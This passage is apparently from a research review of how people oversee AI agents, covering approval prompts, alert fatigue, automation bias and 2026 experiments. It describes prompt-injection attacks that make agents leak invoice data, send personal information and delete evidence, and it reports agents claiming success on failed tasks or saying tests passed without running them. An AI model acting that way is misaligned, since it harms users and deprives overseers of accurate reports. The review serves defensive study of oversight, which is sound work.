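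If repeated, uninformative alerts are the problem, the remedy is to remove them. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell modestly, from 93% to 86%, after staff retired the irrelevant ones. Timing may matter too. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a chart for another purpose.

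A standing rule for agents removes repeated requests, but it also covers requests that look identical and carry different risks, like the two test runs in the auth.ts task. A low acceptance rate for alerts doesn't show that clinicians missed many real problems, because they often have good reason to override an alert, and Ancker and colleagues did not determine which overrides were mistakes.

### Deferring to the machine

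A reviewer can be rested, read the whole request and still approve a harmful action because the agent's explanation sounds right. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people accept automated suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and that they agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues don't report the size of either effect. A better remedy than a break or a shorter queue, neither of which would address this problem, is to have the reviewer form a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or check the request against independent evidence.

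Automation bias may matter more for agents than for browser warnings or medical alerts. A doctor who dismisses a drug alert trusts their own judgement over the machine's, so habituation makes dismissal more likely while automation bias makes it less likely. When a reviewer must approve each action an agent proposes, both make approval more likely.

### Bainbridge's irony and the loss of skill

The loss of skill that Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) builds up over a longer period, as operators get less practice at the work. It matters most when the system fails, because failures often occur in the unusual cases that demand the most skill. A developer who has let an agent write all the database code for a year may approve routine changes without trouble but fail to recognise one that will corrupt the data.

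Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people who delegate work to agents and then review it become passive observers, with fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and solve problems themselves. Experts may lose these skills, and beginners may never acquire them.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers use approvals as a sign of success in training, careless approvals will reward the agent for whatever made approval easy, such as a confident summary or an oversimplified plan. An agent might learn which problems its reviewer tends to miss. They present this loop as a risk, not as something researchers have observed in a deployed system.

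Little of their evidence measures people overseeing agents. The most direct evidence comes from a study in which experienced developers using coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence also includes first-hand accounts from developers who find reviewing agents' work tedious. Much of the rest concerns chatbots or older forms of automation, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

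This evidence is mostly about people who hand over the work itself, so it doesn't show that approving an agent's actions causes a loss of skill. A user who delegates all their coding and approves the results may well lose skill, but a professional reviewer who still writes code every week may not. It is plausible that oversight itself causes a loss of skill, but this is largely untested.

### Supporting the reviewer

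Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of support, to be used in combination:

| Support | Examples | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording a view before seeing the agent's; stating what assumption an approval rests on | Automation bias |
| Decision design | Limiting which actions need approval; reviewing related changes together | Repeated, uninformative prompts |
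| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and refusals; planting known errors | Undetected loss of scrutiny |
| Training and exercises | Doing the task regularly without AI; learning which errors to expect | Loss of skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Declining attention |
| Role design | Choosing expert reviewers who don't benefit from approval; removing output targets | Inability or unwillingness to refuse |

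The older studies support some of these measures better than others. Mackworth's results are good evidence for breaks, and Ancker and colleagues' results favour removing repeated prompts. The browser study is a reason for caution about friction, because an extra click did not appear to make people more careful. Mitchell and colleagues want friction that makes the reviewer think, which may work better but takes longer. If a question added 15 seconds to a 30-second decision, one person could review at most 80 requests an hour instead of 120.

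Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers may adjust their behavior to score well. A reviewer with a minimum review time, for example, could leave the prompt open without reading it. The data can also be ambiguous, because a falling refusal rate could mean that the reviewer has stopped checking or that the agent has improved.

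Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that evaluating a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Following a plan is harder, but that doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Akhawe and Felt's users behaved more sensibly than earlier laboratory studies had suggested, and only long-term studies could show whether the same will be true of people who review agents' actions.

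Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that a reviewer has to be alert and knowledgeable to use an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can mislead. Better software also can't replace a break or remove a production target. The Android and browser results give this reply some support. Most people did not read the permissions they were shown, and users opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings.

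Mitchell and colleagues also answer a last objection, that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers align AI systems more closely with what people want. They argue that nobody has shown AI systems to be reliable enough to go without oversight, and that current safety rules still require it. They add that training on human preferences cannot replace oversight if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical. They would accept approvals as a training signal only if developers audited those approvals against an independent measure of how well the reviewers were checking.

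## Experiments on people approving single agent actions

Several experiments published in 2026 measured how often people stop a harmful action when an agent asks them to approve it. The rates ranged from 13.6% to about 76%. Much of the difference comes from how often harmful requests appeared, what the approval prompt showed, and whether participants had other work to do at the same time.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

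Anthropic published the largest controlled experiment in August 2026, in the article announcing auto mode as the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

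The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The other two combinations follow from these totals:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

These figures suggest that a person will rarely catch what an automated reviewer misses. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and testers refused about 5% of those. Combining both sets of refusals would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw fewer prompts might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

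The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits Brandwine's claim that reviewers deteriorate, but deterioration explains only a small part of the failure. If testers had caught 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. They missed about five in six dangerous commands from the beginning, unlike the reviewer in Turan's model, who starts by catching everything.

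The decline may also reflect differences between testers. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, so testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether the same person got worse over time.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic reports no false-alarm rates for this comparison. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have had the same catch rate as the testers, and a program that blocked everything would have caught 100%. Anthropic did report in an earlier article that auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary use, but that figure comes from an earlier version and a different set of actions. There is no equivalent figure for the testers.

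The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. A tester loses nothing if an agent wipes a practice codebase, and may reasonably assume that a paid study won't let them do real damage. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than most overreach. Their level of experience is also unclear. The article calls them professional testers, but the chart caption, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, calls them developers.

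Anthropic was also testing its own product. Auto mode targets commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so it should do especially well on clearly dangerous ones. Willison accepts that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also wants independent verification of Anthropic's broader security claims. The gap of 75 percentage points is too large for a small bias in the test to explain, but neither figure is a reliable estimate for developers protecting their own code.

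### The invoice example

In Anthropic's experiment, a careful tester could see the danger in the command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a request where the danger isn't visible. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. A note from one vendor contains planted instructions (a prompt injection attack) that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

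The user has permitted the email tool and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, but approving it sends the auditor the data the user wanted to withhold. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because the reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

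To find out what reviewers need to see, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice trials, each person judged 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's rules, some on their own and some through their cumulative effect.

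| Interface | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact request | The description and the exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | The exact request, the user's original rules and all earlier events in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
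| Summary of consequences | The same facts as the log, organised around the effect of the request | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the summary would quote the user's restriction, identify the file and recipient, and note that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It would leave the reviewer to judge whether the request broke the rules. Each statement was linked to the events behind it, which a separate program recorded, so the reviewer didn't have to trust the agent's account.

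Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the ordinary prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the summary. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and scenarios, the summary's advantage over the log was 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 fewer unsafe approvals per hundred to 3.8 more, so the summary may have helped a great deal or not at all. The evidence that it saved time is slightly better, since the interval for that difference ran from 0.1 to 11 seconds faster.

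The summary did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such violations with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account may work better.

More information also made reviewers slower and more likely to refuse safe requests. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and performs as the volunteers did. With the ordinary prompt, the reviewer would spend about four and a half hours, stop four or five harmful actions, and block about 83 safe ones. With the summary, the reviewer would spend more than nine hours, stop seven or eight harmful actions, and block about 140 safe ones. Better prompts can therefore help reviewers catch more harmful actions, but they worsen the shortage of reviewing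 time.

The volunteers saw only correct summaries. In a separate test, the program that produced the summaries flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked six as having too little evidence to judge. A confident but incomplete summary could mislead a reviewer. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk and call for an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries.

### Agents turned against their users

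Participants in both of these experiments had to answer a request before the agent could continue. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied people who were using an agent to get something done, without telling them that an attacker had compromised it. They recruited 303 people through the research platform Prolific. Each person completed three of nine tasks, and every task contained an attack:

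| Task | What the compromised agent did |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Followed hidden text that told it to change a spelling |
| Choose a job candidate | Favoured a candidate whose CV contained invisible instructions |
| Report on a depression questionnaire | Gave a dangerously high score to a patient who was not severely depressed |
| Assess a candidate's code | Misjudged the code because of a planted comment |
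| Answer a question from the web | Stopped searching and made up citations |
| Suggest a software library | Recommended a malicious package |
| Book a health appointment and a flight | Put private health information in the flight booking |
| Review and answer email | Sent personal information to the attacker and deleted the evidence |
| Compare transport options | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |

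A questionnaire asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. With only a warning at the start of the experiment, 8.6% noticed something, and 2.7% correctly described the attack. A reminder beside every reply raised the share who noticed to 20%. An alert that interrupted the user when the agent produced suspicious output raised that share to 25%, and 17.2% correctly described the attack.

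The interrupting alert helped most when people could easily check what the agent had done. Compared with the opening warning, it raised the share who noticed something from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for transport and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Users can see a strange spelling on the page, but they have to look up the real fare to confirm that the one shown is inflated.

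The alerts also had an unwanted effect. People who saw the reminder or the interrupting alert but missed the attack often said they trusted the system more afterwards. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety."

The interrupting alert would be harder to build than the experiment suggests, because a real system would have to recognise the suspicious output. It would miss some attacks and interrupt users over harmless output. If false alarms were common, users might learn to dismiss the alerts, as many Chrome users dismissed SSL warnings. Every task included an attack, so the experiment can't show how often people would have suspected an honest agent.

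The exact percentages are also uncertain. Li and colleagues describe three groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their tables give 183, 60 and 60. They define the 8.6%, 20% and 25% as shares of participants, yet elsewhere they count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. An overall share can't be higher than the share in every group, so the lower figures may be averages across tasks. The results show more reliably that few people noticed the attacks than how much each warning helped.

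People can also avoid an attack without noticing it. In an experiment for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example through hidden information or misleading default settings. Compared with people who used the sites alone, they avoided the manipulation more often in ten of sixteen tasks, equally often in four and less often in two, but they reported noticing fewer manipulative designs. Some stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided a trick they hadn't seen. Even when people notice few attacks, then, they won't necessarily let nearly all of them succeed, though they can avoid the ones they miss only by luck or general caution.

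### Why the catch rates differ

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions were overreach. The participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

The other source is a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players made 409,000 decisions and that about 34% of the commands were threats. The game is an informal project with self-selected players, but it provides results for individual commands.

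| Study | How often harm appeared | What participants were doing | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One command per session | Coding, with approval prompts along the way | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Every task | Completing tasks with an agent | 8.6% to 25% (noticed, not necessarily stopped) |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | Approving or denying actions | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% of commands | Looking for threats in a game | About 66% |
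| Hossain and colleagues | Half of requests | Approving or denying requests | 45% to 75.8%, depending on the interface |

The base rate is probably only part of the explanation. Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose by 23 points when targets were rare. Adding that to the 55% that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers missed with an ordinary prompt gives 78%, which is still lower than the 86.4% that Anthropic's testers missed, even though the testers' commands were clearly dangerous. This comparison is rough because the tasks were very different. Rarity also can't explain the results of Li and colleagues, whose participants faced an attack in every task.

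In the two studies with the lowest rates, participants were also trying to finish a task, and safety was at most a side issue. In the other three, judging the agent's actions was the whole job, and players of the game were told to expect threats. This difference may matter as much as the base rate. One of Li and colleagues' participants said they had missed the risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems." However, no experiment has given people the same requests both as their main job and as an interruption, so the size of this effect is unknown.

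What the prompt shows also affects how many harmful actions people catch. When Hossain and colleagues changed only the interface, the catch rate rose from 45% to 75.8%. Yan's participants saw a plain description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved. They averaged about eight seconds per decision, half the median time for Hossain and colleagues' ordinary prompt, and still caught a larger share of the harmful actions. Quick decisions can therefore be careful, especially when the description makes the consequence clear.

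Coding prompts often do not make the consequence of approval clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In the browser game, players most often missed `npm run analyze`, approving it 64.7% of the time. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server. The second test run in the auth.ts task has a similar weakness. Showing the history doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't read it, which is a reason to put the consequence in the prompt itself.

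Catch rates also vary widely by type of action within a single study. In the game, players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of commands that would have accessed things outside the task, such as stored passwords. They also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, a routine step for developers. In Yan's experiment, 20.6% of participants allowed the agent to post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88.2% allowed it to call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would probably welcome it. Some of the "missed" overreach may therefore be actions that participants were happy to accept even though they went beyond the assigned task.

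The same problem affects automated reviewers. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) examined 1,435 actions from 50 real sessions by six developers and classed 291 as going beyond what the user had authorised, such as deleting a folder in a different project. Auto mode flagged six of the 291, or 2.1%, compared with 89% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment. Auto mode's rules looked for commands that are dangerous in themselves, and most of the 291 were not. The base rate also depends on which actions count as violations. By the paper's definition, about 20% of the actions were violations, but auto mode blocked only seven of the 1,435.

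The effect of stakes is harder to assess because none of these experiments put participants' own data or money at risk. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said how closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. In the experiment with manipulative websites, participants almost always checked the agent's work when it explicitly asked them to confirm something like an order. Both findings suggest people would be more careful with a payment than with a routine command.

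Li and colleagues argue the opposite, that people recognise risky tasks but don't act more safely. Participants rated the attack on the depression questionnaire as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. This is weak evidence because, in their published sample rating question, Li and colleagues disclose the attack before asking how severe it is. Participants may have understood the danger only after being told about the attack.

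Differences in expertise probably explain less. Yan's participants had no software background and caught far more than Anthropic's testers, though they judged everyday actions instead of shell commands. Li and colleagues report that technical experts were worse at noticing attacks than other users, but with the opening warning the rates were 6.8% and 9.6%. In groups of 69 and 114, that gap is too small to show that expertise makes people more vulnerable. The result suggests, though, that general technical knowledge offers little protection to someone who isn't looking for an attack.

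### Which experiment is closest to real use

Anthropic's experiment is the closest match for a developer who approves commands while working. The prompts interrupt other work, and harmful requests are rare, perhaps coming after dozens of safe ones. The 13.6% could be too low for developers, who have more reason to protect their own systems than testers have to protect a practice codebase. It could also be too high for subtle overreach, since the test used clearly dangerous commands. Even a developer who read every prompt would miss the problem in the invoice example unless the prompt also explained where the file came from.

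Hossain and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to how a dedicated reviewer would perform, such as someone on a payments or security team whose job is to judge requests. The match is closer if another system has already removed most of the safe requests. Even then, probably fewer than half of the remaining requests would be harmful, and the reviewer would work for much longer than the volunteers' 20 minutes. Hossain and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with different proportions of harmful requests. Until someone does, their 75.8% catch rate is best read as what attentive people can achieve in a short session with good information, not what to expect from a reviewer at work.

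## Experiments on people checking plans, progress and finished work

A person who reviews an agent's work in larger units makes fewer decisions and has more context for each one. They might approve a plan, check progress at a few points, or inspect the result, perhaps with related changes grouped together, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Some developers already work this way. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live, and reviewing its work afterwards. Experiments have tested versions of most of these.

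### When to stop and check

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) began with observations of eight people using agents for tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When a result looked wrong, people usually read the agent's log from the start until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

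Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the time a task is expected to take from one checkpoint onward:

expected time = time to check + (chance that every step so far is right × expected time for the rest) + (for each step where the first error could be: its chance × time to find it, explain the fix, redo the work from there and finish the task)

Suppose a task has two steps. The agent gets each step right 80% of the time and takes 60 seconds to redo a step. The user needs 10 seconds for a check and 5 seconds to inspect each step when looking for an error. Explaining the fix takes the same time whenever the user finds the error, so the example leaves it out.

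Once the user knows the first step is right, the second has an expected time of B. The user always spends 10 seconds checking. One time in five, they also spend 65 seconds finding the error and waiting for the agent to redo the step, which may then fail again:

B = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 60 + B), so B = 28.75 seconds

If the user checks after each step, the expected time for the whole task is:

A = 10 + 0.8 × 28.75 + 0.2 × (5 + 60 + A), so A = 57.5 seconds

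If the user checks only at the end, an error in the first step means redoing both:

A = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 120 + A) + 0.16 × (10 + 60 + 28.75), so A = 63.5 seconds

The 0.16 is the chance that the first step is right and the second is wrong. The extra check saves six seconds on average. If the agent got each step right 95% of the time, the extra check would instead lengthen the task from 21.3 seconds to 27.9. All these times exclude the agent's first run, which takes two minutes either way.

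The example also shows why early errors matter most. With a single check at the end, finding an error and redoing the work takes 125 seconds if the error is in the first step, but only 70 if it is in the second. The gap widens as tasks get longer, because more work builds on the first mistake.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The checks saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the checks added 4.5%, because the earlier ones had found nothing and there was little work to redo. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

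These results show that a few well-placed checks can beat a single late one. Participants did not try per-action approval, so the results don't show how the schedule compares with it, although simulations suggested that very frequent checks would also be slow. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The model also assumes that a check always reveals any existing error, but in the earlier study of eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

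A schedule of checks that minimises time will allow many errors. For a 16-step task, the model places a check at nearly every step when the agent gets each step right 70% of the time or less, but only one check, at the end, when the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. Even at 99% accuracy, about 15% of such tasks would contain an error. That is acceptable if the user can redo the work, but not if a step can't be undone, such as a bank transfer.

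### Approving the plan

Checking an agent's plan lets a person catch errors before the agent starts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely they involved the person. The agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to correct problematic actions as much once the actions were visible.

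This makes sense if reviewing a plan removes some bad steps in advance but does little to prepare the reviewer for those that come up later. Chen and colleagues' interviews are consistent with this explanation. Whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had, but also on whether they recognised when their judgement was needed.

An approved plan also doesn't cover decisions the agent makes while working. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared what coding agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 sessions recorded from real developers. In the 2,646 sessions with both a usable plan and a log of actions, agents left an average of 27.7% of the planned steps undone.

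An agent should sometimes abandon a step in its plan, such as when it planned to edit one file and then finds the bug in another. Developers were no more likely to correct the code later when the agent had strayed further from its plan. But the person who approved the plan has not approved the change. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, argues that users need enough knowledge, visibility and control to step in before small divergences turn into serious failures. Approving a plan gives users none of these after work begins, unless the agent has to come back to them when its plan changes.

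### Watching the agent work

A user can instead follow the agent as it works. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested this kind of supervision on manipulative websites, using recordings of Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised eight more by watching the recordings, which they could pause, or skip to signal disagreement with the agent. On a site with harmful default settings, 33% of participants avoided them when working alone and 80% when supervising. On a site that falsely implied registration was required, supervision reduced the share who avoided registering from 40% to 25%.

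Supervision improved the results overall, but the agent may deserve much of the credit. When Operator worked on the same 16 tasks without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 and paused to ask the user in the other five. In the 11 tasks it could handle alone, at least 90% of supervised attempts avoided the trap. The five where it needed an answer were much harder:

| Manipulation | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
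|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervision still helped in four of the five. This suggests that a pause at the right moment may be valuable. But only about half of the 22 participants did each task in each condition, so the individual percentages are imprecise.

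Following the agent also narrowed what people looked at. Several participants considered only the product the agent had selected and ignored the rest of the page. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then returned to the website and decided they would not have bought them. The agent had done nothing dangerous, but the user had stopped comparing the options, so their approval failed to confirm their intent.

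### Silent defects in finished code

People have the most information when they review finished work, because they can test the result instead of predicting it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well 36 people with at least basic Python skills reviewed a coding agent's finished work. Each participant used the agent on six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a visible failure, and one with a silent defect, which was code that was wrong but passed the automated checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and take as long as they needed.

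Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 cases:

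| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Examined a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after examining the relevant risk | 26 |
| Fixed the defect some other way | 2 |

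Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness explains few of the failures. The most common problem was that they never examined a particular requirement. They reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its code, which produced no useful evidence. Once they had evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. These results suggest that reviewers need help deciding what to test more than they need reminders to be careful.

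The second round supports this. After seeing how their first three solutions performed, participants did extra checking about as often as before, but more of it concerned specific requirements. They produced evidence of the defect in 57% of cases, up from 42%, and recognised it in 54%, up from 31%. Practice may also have contributed to these gains.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of agents made no detectable difference, so people who delegate a lot of work to agents don't necessarily learn to review it.

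A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Across the whole experiment, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure. If the effect is real, people reviewing more reliable agents will see fewer failures that remind them to check.

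The overall fix rate of 28 in 71 depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, because participants fixed 75% of the billing errors but only 8% of those in a task called Conflicts. The tasks were also short. Someone reviewing a real change to a large program would have more places to look, though colleagues might catch what one person missed.

### Better displays and the agent's own account

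A better display of the agent's work might guide people who don't know where to look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this idea, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows a browsing agent's plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the existing display. One task was to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets for a family. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

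The second study compared three shorter displays, each tested on different tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification, though the different tasks may account for some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since an agent can follow a reasonable process and still copy down the wrong price.

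For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full log, with links from each requirement to the relevant evidence. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the old one. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display, down from 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

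With so few participants, the true effect of the new display on accuracy could be anything from a large improvement to a moderate decline. The rise in misplaced confidence is also uncertain, but a plausible cause is that the researchers relied on the agent's own log to mark each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. Hossain and colleagues' summary of consequences avoided this weakness by using events that a separate program had recorded.

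Agents' own accounts are a poor basis for review. *CURA* (2026), which presents a program for monitoring agents that operate computers, tested an agent on 361 tasks. The agent failed 71 and claimed success on 64 of those. It never reported a failure, so a user who inspected only reported failures would have missed all 71. The researchers found no sign of strategic deception.

Reports of successful work also leave out a great deal. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding sessions, the agent's final message mentioned only about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and listing them all would make the report no easier to read than the log. More seriously, some reports claimed results without the work to support them. One said that all tests had passed, although the log showed that the agent had only searched the test files and never run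 them.

The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. Someone who approves a plan and later compares it with the report could therefore find that they match even though the agent did something else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared sequences of broad action types, such as reading or writing, so their result doesn't show how often reports misled anyone. But it is a good reason to check results against the log or the finished files.

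### When an action cannot be undone

Reviewing larger units reduces the number of decisions, but it may not reduce the work by as much. In the earlier example, twenty agents sent 600 requests an hour, which would take five hours to review at 30 seconds each. If one review of finished work replaced every 20 requests, there would be 30 reviews an hour. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. At 10 minutes per review, 30 reviews would again take five hours. This overstates the reviewing time, because the participants' times include working with the agent, but careful review of results still takes considerable time. The more dependable gain is that agents don't have to stop and wait for an answer before every action.

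Late review suits work that a user can reverse. A defect in new code does little damage if someone finds it before release, and a reviewer who can run the code gets evidence that no approval prompt could provide. After the agent has sent an email, made a payment or deleted something without a backup, late review can at best limit the damage, for example by prompting the user to change a leaked password. Approving a plan beforehand can prevent such damage, but only if the agent follows the plan.

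Zhou and colleagues' formula treats every error as something the agent can redo, so it counts only lost time. They suggest extending it to include money and other harms, and adding mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be. Ignoring false alarms, a check before an irreversible action is worthwhile when:

chance of a harmful error × share of errors the reviewer catches × loss from the error > cost of the check

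Suppose one such action in 100 is harmful, the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, and each check takes 10 seconds. Checking is worthwhile if a harmful action does more harm than wasting 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, of the user's time. Losing a customer database would easily exceed that, while deleting a folder that the computer can rebuild in a minute would not. A low catch rate weakens the case for asking, but a large enough potential loss can still justify it.

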